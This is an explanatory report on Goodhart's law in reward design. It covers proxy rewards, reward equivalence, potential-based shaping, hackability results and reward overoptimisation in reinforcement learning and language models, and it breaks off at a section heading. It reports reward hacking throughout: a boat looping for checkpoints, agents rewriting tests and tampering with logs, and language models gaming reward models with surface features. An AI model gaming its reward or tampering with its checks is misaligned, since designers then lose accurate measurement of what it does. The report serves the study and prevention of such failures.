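# Goodhart's law in reward design: how optimising a proxy reward can harm the designer's utility

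## The designer's utility, the agent's reward and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. It comes from economics and is now a standard way to describe what goes wrong in reward design, the choice of the numerical signal that shapes a learning agent's behaviour. Designers prefer some outcomes to others but can seldom express that preference as an exact formula, so they usually train the agent on a simpler quantity that normally rises when outcomes improve.

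The designer's utility, U, measures what the designer wants. Many papers call it the true reward or the true objective. The designer trains the agent on a proxy reward, R. Reward hacking is when the agent gains R in a way that lowers U.

New Zealand's emergency departments, for example, worked under a six-hour target. The commentary *Beyond Targets* points out that the purpose was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait. Let R be the share of patients who leave the department within six hours, and U be how well patients fare. Moving a patient into a corridor after five hours and fifty minutes would raise R but do little for U.

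A common example from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward, is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the reward came from checkpoints. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes how the agent learned to loop endlessly, collecting checkpoint rewards instead of finishing.

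### From behaviour to a number

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives a reward at each step, and later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The total over one run is the return, and the policy's expected return is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

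It helps to separate what the agent does from what the designer pays for it. Visit counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. (Papers call them the occupancy measure.) Expected return is then a plain sum of products:

expected return = sum, over all states and actions, of visit count × reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) bases much of its analysis on this identity. A boat race simplified to two states, with invented numbers, illustrates the identity. The boat starts on the course, and at each step it can stay where it is or cross between the course and a lagoon. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit counts of any policy add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. R gives 1 point for each step the boat stays on the course, 2 for each step it stays in the lagoon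 and nothing for crossing. U gives 1 point for each step the boat stays on the course and nothing for anything else.

| Policy | Stay on course | Cross to lagoon | Stay in lagoon | Expected return in R | Expected return in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the course | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cross at once, then stay | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Keep to the course with probability 10/11 at each step; once across, stay | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 5 |

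For the boat that crosses at once, the return in R is 1 × 0 + 9 × 2 = 18. The wavering boat in the last row has visit counts halfway between those of the other two. Because expected return is a linear function of visit counts, its returns are also halfway between theirs on both scales.

Karwowski and colleagues explain that the possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on this solid always reaches its maximum at a corner, so a change in R may either leave the best policy unchanged or move it to another corner. Here the best policy for R switches when the lagoon's reward passes 10/9 of a point per step. At 1.10 points it keeps to the course and U is 10, but at 1.12 points it heads for the lagoon and U is 0.

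A policy's regret is how much less utility the designer gets from it than from the best policy. The regret is 10 for the boat that crosses at once and 5 for the boat that wavers.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection has favoured high proxy reward. Karwowski and colleagues, for example, vary it by adding a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. A large bonus means low pressure, and as the bonus shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the one that is best for R.

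When training starts from a language model that already works passably, researchers more often ask how far training has moved it. KL divergence measures this as the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, averaged over the new policy's outputs. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give one time in a hundred has moved by ln 100, or about 4.6. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective for training on human feedback as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β reduces what the policy gains by moving away from that model.

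### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply in order to control inflation. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a definition of money) that had had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant this as a humorous aside, based on some limited observation but no theory.

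The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*, and closely follows a sentence by Keith Hoskin. Goodhart may not have been the first to describe the problem. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives precedence to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who saw that people exploit the metrics used to judge them. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* mentions Robert K. Merton's 1936 law of unintended consequences as a more general forerunner. It also cites Steven Kerr's classic business paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", whose title could also define the reward designer's problem.

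Neither wording of the law implies that outcomes get worse. A statistical relation can collapse while U stays the same, or while U keeps rising but more slowly than R. For reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues adopt a stronger reading, in which optimising the proxy raises U up to some point and then lowers it. They give the example of a student whose exam marks track understanding until the incentive to score well is strong enough to make cheating worthwhile.

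The usual explanation of the law is also too narrow for machines, because a proxy can fail without anyone reacting to it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* attributes the decay to human reactions, since people on both sides of a target change what they do once it exists.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic set-up, a "regulator" cannot see the true goal and so accepts only cases that score above some cut-off on a metric. In this report's terms, the regulator is the designer, the goal is U and the metric is R.

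Random error in the proxy is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose that R equals U plus a normally distributed random error. Selecting cases with high R then favours both high U and positive errors. If U and the error both average zero and have the same spread, a case with R = 4 has, on average, U = 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant, and unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also mild, at least with errors of this kind, because a higher cut-off for R still raises the average U, though by less than it raises the average R.

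Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy leads to cases where its earlier relation to the goal no longer holds. One cause is a formula that is too simple. For example, a straight line may fit the observed range well but be badly wrong outside it. Another cause is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge under-reads above the speeds it was designed for. Rewards learned from data are prone to the first problem, because strong training moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data.

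In causal Goodhart, the designer's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If many windmills are built in one area based on a wind-speed model, they will alter the wind. A teacher who drills general exam technique raises students' marks on two tests, which makes each mark a weaker predictor of the other. The crudest case is a teacher who alters the grades, which changes the measure without changing what students have learned.

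Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which they treat as possibly legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who doctor the data used by a prediction formula, such as a credit score. Each person raises a variable until the cost of further doctoring outweighs the gain in score. If the cost is c/2 times the square of the change, a variable with weight β rises by β/c and the score rises by β²/c. For example, if β = 2 and c = 1, the score rises by 4.

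How much a proxy is inflated matters less than whether the inflation changes the ranking. In this model, everybody's score rises by the same 4 points, so the ranking of applicants survives, and a statistician who knows the costs can subtract 4 from every score. People still waste effort on the doctoring, though it no longer has any effect. When the cost depends on the percentage change in a variable, the inflation differs from person to person, and the statistician has to lower the weights instead.

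The variants often occur together. CoastRunners most closely resembles the cobra example, because the designers offered a reward and the agent found another way to earn it. A search that tries enough behaviours will find such a way even if the agent has no hostile intent.

### Where the gap comes from

Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order in which U ranks outputs. They also define a "proxy gap", U minus R, for each output. A reward can have a large proxy gap without being misspecified. If R is twice U plus ten, for example, the gap can be large for every output, but R still ranks outputs in the same order as U, and an agent that maximises expected reward behaves just as it would under U. A large gap therefore does not prove harm, so rewards that are equivalent for the agent need separate treatment.

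In practice, the reward diverges from the designer's utility in several ways. When designers write a reward by hand, they pick an event that is easy to count, like reaching a checkpoint, and overlook some way the agent can produce it. When a reward is learned from human choices, people compare two responses and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Wang and colleagues describe the result as many context-dependent values squeezed into one number. Training on that number brings out whatever reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. Replacing the human raters with an AI judge adds that judge's own blind spots. Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons themselves, without an explicit reward model, but its implicit objective can also misrepresent what people prefer, according to research cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable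 nor Sufficient* (2026).

Tests measure only part of what the designer wants, even though they look safer because a program either passes its unit tests or fails them. For example, a checker that scores only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score to sound working and to a lucky guess with invented working.

Even if the designer's formula is correct, the training algorithm can receive the wrong reward because of how the world is measured. A sensor may be faulty, like the wind gauge. An agent that can act on its surroundings may also change what the sensor picks up, and Wang and colleagues list rewritten tests, tampered logs and tricks with camera angles as examples.

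### What a learning agent adds

So far R has stood for what the agent pursues, which is a simplification. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to maximise R. This gap between R and the trained agent's behaviour is separate from the gap between U and R.

Maier and colleagues use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall into three errors that add up. Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent every policy. Estimation error arises because the agent trains on a finite sample of situations rather than the full range it will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops, often on purpose, before it has found the best available policy. The assumption is false if any of these errors is above zero,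 and they argue that in practice all three are.

By itself, this conclusion is weak, since an error of one part in a million would also make the assumption false. The estimation error is the one to worry about, because it can produce competent behaviour aimed at the wrong thing. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned to recognise insects in natural photographs but fails when the background is unusual, because it learned to associate foliage with insects. The training objective was sound, but the sample didn't determine which feature mattered. They note that one can also count estimation error as a second source of misspecification, so the distinction between the two gaps depends partly on how one classifies the error.

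The second gap does not always hurt the designer. Suppose training in the miniature boat race stops early and produces the wavering policy in the table's last row. Its return in R is 4 points below the maximum, which is an optimisation error, but U is 5. If training had fully maximised R, U would have been 0.

Theoretical work on Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning mostly ignores the second gap. It assumes an agent that maximises R, or comes as close as the optimisation pressure allows, and examines what happens to U. Karwowski and colleagues ran their experiments with value iteration, which computes a nearly exact solution for a small, fully known environment, so any utility lost comes from the difference between U and R.

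## Checking whether the reward ranks behaviour as the designer does

If U is the designer's utility, a proxy such as 2U + 10 leaves the agent's choice between outputs unchanged. Other changes of scale preserve the agent's choices only in some kinds of decision, and fewer do so when outcomes depend on chance or the agent has to act over several steps.

### Changes of scale

If an agent makes a single choice among certain outcomes worth 2, 5 and 9 in the designer's utility U, any strictly increasing transformation of U keeps the best option on top. Squaring, for example, gives 4, 25 and 81. A monotonic transformation that is flat in places can create ties. If the designer caps the reward at 5, the agent has no reason to choose the 9 over the 5. A non-monotonic transformation can put the wrong option first even in this simplest case.

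Now suppose that one option gives a U of 5 for certain and the other is a coin flip between 0 and 9. The flip averages 4.5, so the designer prefers the certain option. If the reward is the square of U, the certain option is worth 25 and the flip averages 40.5, so the agent chooses the flip. Squaring stretches the top of the scale, which makes risky options more attractive, and taking square roots has the opposite effect. Between a certain 4 and the same coin flip, the designer would choose the flip, but an agent trained on the square root of U compares 2 with an average of 1.5 and chooses the certain option.

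Positive affine transformations preserve the designer's ranking of gambles because the average of aU + b is a times the average of U, plus b. No other transformation preserves the ranking of all gambles. The designer is indifferent between 4.5 for sure and the coin flip, so the transformed value of 4.5 must be halfway between the transformed values of 0 and 9. The same argument applies to every other pair of outcomes and every weighting of the coin, and only a straight line satisfies all these conditions. This is the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) takes as its starting point.

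Even without chance, a reward that ranks single steps correctly can misrank courses of action that last several steps. Suppose one course of action earns a U of 3 and then another 3, while the alternative earns 5 and then 0. The totals are 6 and 5, so the designer prefers the first. If the designer makes each step's reward the square of its U, the totals become 18 and 25, and the agent prefers the second. Squaring the totals would have kept the order, but the agent adds up rewards that are already squared.

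Adding a constant to each step's reward can change how the reward ranks behaviour if the agent can influence when a run ends. It is harmless if every run lasts equally long. For example, ignoring discounting, a one-step run with a total reward of 4 beats a three-step run with a total of 3. An extra point per step changes the totals to 5 and 6, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the run.

### Rewards that rank every policy alike

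Over many steps, the expected returns of whole policies matter. R ranks all policies exactly as U does only if the expected returns in R are a positive affine transformation of those in U, so that plotting one against the other puts every policy on a single rising straight line. (If U or R gives every policy the same return, there is nothing to rank.) The rewards at individual steps need not be related in this way.

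Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if a combination of three operations turns one into the other. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant multiplies every expected return by that constant. Potential-based shaping shifts every expected return by the same amount. Redistributing reward over next states leaves expected returns unchanged.

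The miniature boat race fails this test. On the graph, keeping to the course is at (10, 10), crossing at once is at (0, 18) and crossing back and forth for ever is at (0, 0), and no straight line passes through all three. A designer who can score a few policies in both U and R can use the same test. If any three of the points don't lie on a rising line, U and R are not equivalent, but even if all the points do, policies the designer hasn't scored might not.

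### Reward shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress because the event they care about is rare and a learner may take a very long time to reach it by chance. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to avoid such loops. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how promising the state is. With discount factor γ, a move from s to s′ then earns an additional

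γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent starts in a state A with potential 0, next to a state B with potential 10. Moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which discounting reduces to −9, so the round trip earns nothing. If the designer had instead rewarded each move to B with 9 points and given no penalty for moving back, an agent that moved between the two states for ever would earn a discounted total of 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47 points.

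The same cancellation happens on every route. Each later state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount, so over an endless run only minus the potential of the starting state remains. No policy can change where it starts, so the bonus shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. The paper also proves a converse, that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works.

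For runs that can end, the potential of the final state must be zero, as in the definition that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. This explains the trouble with the extra point per step. Adding a constant to each step's reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential if the run is endless. If the run ends, shaping also requires a correction at the last step, where the potential drops to zero, and the constant reward leaves that correction out.

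Safe shaping also has limited benefits. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial estimates of future return already include the potential. The bonus therefore works as a head start. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) found in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise expected return, shaping leaves the average adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier.

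### Other harmless changes

Redistribution over next states relies on the agent maximising average reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 in both cases is equivalent to 8 in one and 0 in the other. The designer can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens. Whether either change preserves equivalence depends on the environment's transition probabilities. If the probability of reaching the state with reward 8 rises to 0.9, the action's average reward is 7.2 under the redistributed reward and still 4 under the original. A reward that is exactly equivalent to U in a simulator may therefore stop being equivalent outside it.

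A looser standard requires only that U and R have the same best policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward that meet this standard. The designer may choose any value for each state, as long as the best actions under U achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less. The designer also chooses how much less, so the order of the inferior policies can change completely.

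That freedom is risky unless the optimiser is perfect. Suppose the lagoon gives a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 2. Keeping to the course is now best under both U and R. But settling in the lagoon scores 4.5 in R and 0 in U, whereas a boat that stays on the course a tenth of the time and otherwise shuttles back and forth scores 1 in both. If training stops early, it may well produce a boat that settles in the lagoon.

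The distinction also matters when an algorithm infers the reward from data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that many different rewards can fit the same data, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. For instance, demonstrations by a perfect expert show which policies are best but not how the rest rank. A reward learned from them may be good enough for computing the best policy in the same environment, but not for deciding which of two mediocre policies is safer to deploy.

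### Hackable and unhackable pairs

Since exact equivalence is so demanding, a designer might settle for a proxy that misses some distinctions but never reverses the designer's ranking of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if they rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when U does not, or distinguish two that U treats as equal. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is trivially unhackable, but useless for training.

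Their example is a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

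In this example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the cases where the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking disappear. When the owner values all three rooms equally and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, cleaning the attic for certain and no other room scores 1 in both the owner's utility U and the proxy R. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores 1.9 in U but only 0.9 in R, so the proxy ranks the second policy lower even though the owner prefers it.

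Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. The graph of policies shows why. Any blend of two policies' visit counts belongs to some policy, as with the wavering boat, so the points on the graph fill a solid shape without holes or dents. If the shape has any width, the designer can start from a point inside it and move slightly right and down. The new point is also a policy, with more U and less R than the old one, so the pair is hackable. A shape without width is a line segment. If the segment rises, the rewards are equivalent, and if it falls, they are opposed. If it is horizontal or vertical, one of the rewards is trivial.

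Considering only good policies does not help. The policies within some fixed margin of the best one for R still cover an area of the graph, however small the margin, and so do nearly deterministic policies.

The result is different for finite sets of policies, because the graph then consists of separate points. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a partner is to start with R equal to U and change R gradually until two policies that U ranks differently first tie. R then ranks those two equally but reverses none of U's rankings. With the lagoon at 0.5 points, the boat race is unhackable for deterministic policies, whose points are (10, 10), (0, 4.5) and (0, 0), but becomes hackable when the random policies between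 them are included.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized", which is somewhat stronger than their theorem supports. The theorem counts a reversal however little utility is at stake, and it includes policies that no training run would reach. By this standard, a reward with an error in the ninth decimal place is generally as hackable as the one in CoastRunners. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem does rule out certifying a slightly simplified reward as safe for all policies by its ranking alone. The designer has to restrict the policies, limit the optimisation or find out how much utility the designer could lose from the reversals.

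### Preferences that no summed reward can express

All this assumes that the designer's preferences take the form of a utility that adds up over time. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly what conditions preferences must satisfy for this hypothesis to be true.

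They start with preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee that some utility for whole histories exists:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
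- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

To turn a utility for whole histories into a reward that the designer can give step by step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step before two different futures may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which can depend on the step, but may not change the preference in any other way. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. The reward is then unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. The theorem also covers a designer who sees more than the agent does, provided that the reward can depend on what the designer sees.

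Some reasonable-sounding goals violate the axioms. For example, a taxi firm might want the highest average earnings subject to an average safety score of at least zero. Plan A earns 4 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1, so the firm must choose A. Plan C earns nothing but has a safety score of 1. If the firm instead has to choose between a 50–50 mixture of A and C and a 50–50 mixture of B and C, both mixtures meet the safety requirement, and they earn 2 and 5 on average. The firm now prefers the mixture with B, which violates the independence axiom. No single utility, and hence no summed reward, can reproduce these choices.

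An aversion to variability causes a different problem. Suppose the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. A designer who dislikes variable totals strongly enough wants the agent to choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot produce this behaviour. The designer can easily fix this by including the earlier result in the state, so that the reward can depend on it.

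Bowling and colleagues argue that people can act irrationally while pursuing goals they could state rationally, so human inconsistency is a less serious objection than it may seem. They perhaps worry too little about completeness. A designer may have no view on how to trade delay against danger, but a numerical reward fixes that trade-off anyway.

### When a different reward serves the designer better

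For an agent that can't plan or learn perfectly, a reward that ranks policies as U does isn't always the best one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness, averaged over the environments it may face. Fitness here corresponds to U, and the reward is only a means of raising it.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry. Water had no direct effect on fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and only a narrow range of values around it was useful.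 Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal rarely ate.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found an even larger effect in a simulated bird that looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the same square, and it could not remember where it had already looked. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current location, and then searched for the best weights.

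| Agent | Worms eaten per million steps |
|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded only for eating | about 9 |
| Agent acting at random | about 6,000 |
| Limited agent with the best reward found | about 74,500 |
| Agent that tracks where worms could be | about 115,300 |

The bird did far worse than chance when its reward was the designer's own goal. The best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. This was a badly wrong description of what the designer wanted, but it made up for the bird's missing memory.

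Sorg (2011) named this search for a reward *The Optimal Reward Problem* in a doctoral thesis. Whether to give the agent a reward other than U depends on the agent's limits. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. A reward other than U helped at intermediate depths, but not at eight steps or more, where the bird could always foresee its next meal. They conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from a reward other than the designer's own. A designer who switches to a more capable agent therefore can't assume that the old reward still suits it.

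More basically, this check requires a way to measure U. In these experiments the researchers could measure fitness or count worms exactly, and so compare thousands of candidate rewards. Gupta and colleagues automate a similar search. An inner loop trains an agent on a blend of the designer's primary reward and additional hints. An outer loop adjusts the blend to improve the trained agent's performance on the primary reward alone, and it can reduce the weight of a misleading hint to zero. This protects the designer from bad hints but not from a bad primary reward. If U can't be written down, the primary reward is itself a proxy, and the outer loop optimises that proxy.

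### A procedure for checking a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives designers eight checks for a proposed reward. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | R rewards a way of behaving instead of an outcome | Define the shaping separately and use a safe method, or remove it |
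| 2. Preference order | People agree that one run is better, but R scores it lower | Change R to match |
| 3. Risk tolerance | R makes gambles worthwhile that people would reject | Adjust R to an acceptable level of risk |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents repeatedly misbehave in a way that R encourages | Remove the encouragement |
| 5. Missing attributes | R leaves out an outcome that matters | Add it |
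| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tunes R until agents perform better | Tune only the separate shaping reward, or improve how R measures outcomes |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication omits the discount factor, step length or ending conditions | Write out the whole problem and the reasons for each choice |

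Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 used reward shaping, and possibly another two. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Most of the published rewards failed the first three checks, and in some tests all of them did. The sample is small and covers a single application, though Knox and colleagues suspect the same flaws are common elsewhere.

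The warning about trial and error is compatible with the work on optimal rewards, whose whole method is trial and error, as long as the designer keeps two separate functions. One is the designer's best measure of outcomes, which changes only when the designer finds a mistake in it. The other is the reward that the agent trains on, which the designer may tune freely while judging the results by the first function. A designer who uses one function for both and adjusts it to get better driving can no longer tell whether the driving has changed or only the measure of it.

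The checks on preference order and risk need no trained agent, only a few well-chosen outcomes. Suppose a reward gives a car 10 points for completing a trip safely, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for a crash. It passes the check on preference order, since everyone agrees that a safe trip is better than no trip and that no trip is better than a crash. To check risk tolerance, the designer finds the indifference point, the crash probability p at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

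(1 − p) × 10 − p × 1,000 = 0, so p = 10/1,010, or about 1 in 101.

An agent that maximises this reward will set out whenever it expects to crash less often than once in 101 trips, which no passenger would accept. The designer ranked the three outcomes correctly but spaced them wrongly, the same mistake as squaring U before a coin flip. Multiplying all three rewards by 100 would not help, because a positive affine transformation does not change the indifference point.

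The designer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to the penalty. If one crash in 100,000 trips is acceptable, the penalty has to be 10 × 99,999, or 999,990 points. The same method reveals trade-offs between other outcomes. If the original reward also deducts 0.1 points per minute, saving twenty minutes is worth 2 points, and the car will do it even if that raises the probability of a crash by about 1 in 500.

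Correcting the penalty makes the car harder to train. A half-trained car that crashes once in 1,000 trips now averages about −990 points per trip, so it scores best by staying parked. The designer would want that on a public road. In a simulator, where crashes are harmless and the car needs practice, the designer can add a separate shaping reward to get it moving and still judge the trained car by the corrected reward.

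## When more reward stops meaning more utility

Suppose the designer's utility U depends only on the proxy reward R the agent collects, so that U = f(R). If f is non-monotonic, it decreases somewhere, and training that keeps raising R will eventually lower U. For example, heating a cold room makes it more comfortable at first, but too much heat makes it uncomfortable again.

### A peak and a decline

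Take U = R − R²/20. Utility peaks at 5 when R is 10, then falls ever faster.

| R | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 | 4.8 | 0 | −15 |

A designer who checks the proxy before training sees only what a weak agent does. Suppose the check covers five outcomes, with R at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. R ranks all five correctly, and its correlation with U is 0.98. The best-fitting straight line is U = 0.4 + 0.6R, which predicts a U of 18.4 at R = 30. The true value is −15, an example of extremal Goodhart.

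The five points do contain a hint of the peak, because each increase of 2 in R adds less utility than the last: 1.8, then 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. A designer who fits a curve instead of a line could work out where the peak is, but only if the measurements of U are precise and the same curve continues beyond the data.

Suppose training starts at R = 2 and adds 2 points per round. U rises from 1.8 to 5 over the first four rounds and barely changes in the fifth. After eight rounds it is back at 1.8, and after fourteen it is −15. A graph of R shows the same steady rise throughout.

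Even a policy with the right average R can give the designer low utility, because f applies to each outcome separately. A policy that always earns 10 gives the designer a U of 5. A policy that earns 0 half the time and 20 the other half has the same average R, but its U is 0 every time. For this f, average U equals f(average R) minus one twentieth of the variance of R.

Language models often show a peak of this kind. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that, for several reward models, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems called GSM8K rises and then falls as n increases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier findings of the same rise and fall, including some from training methods that use no separate reward model.

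### Thresholds and plateaus

Harm can also begin abruptly. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart*, a 2019 post by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives an example with two goods, x and y. The designer's utility, U, is x + 2y, but the proxy counts only x. Both goods draw on one pool of resources, so x + y can't exceed 20. At the start, x is 2, y is 10 and U is 22. Raising x at first uses only spare resources, so y stays at 10 and U rises to 30 when x reaches 10. After that, each extra unit of x replaces a unit of y, and U falls. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and U is 20, lower than at the start.

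Unlike the quadratic curve, this one shows no slowdown before the decline, because each extra point of R adds exactly one point of U up to the threshold. The commenter adds that even a designer who knows the form of the utility and of the limit can't tell when to stop without knowing how much of the pool is still free. If none is free, the decline starts immediately.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) scored 60,000 responses to a single prompt with a proxy that matched the true reward up to a threshold. Above the threshold, a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when only the top 5% of responses were above it, best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n samples, had a 51% chance of picking one of them with 14 samples and a 92% chance with 50. From about 50 samples on, a gentler selection rule that doesn't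 always take the top scorer achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

On a plateau, U stops rising but doesn't fall, as when U equals R up to 10 and stays at 10 from there on. This f is monotonic, so pushing R from 10 to 30 wastes effort but does no harm by itself. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a language model on legal reasoning, in which the plateau began immediately. The proxy, which rewarded surface features of the text, climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

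Changing a prompt can produce the same pattern without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which a mutated prompt raised a score for the quality of a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model used the right vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects did not improve.

The proxy may level off instead, as with a capped reward. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) gives the example of a camera that can't register anything above a certain brightness. Beyond that point, further gains in R are random fluctuations.

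### When outcomes with equal reward differ

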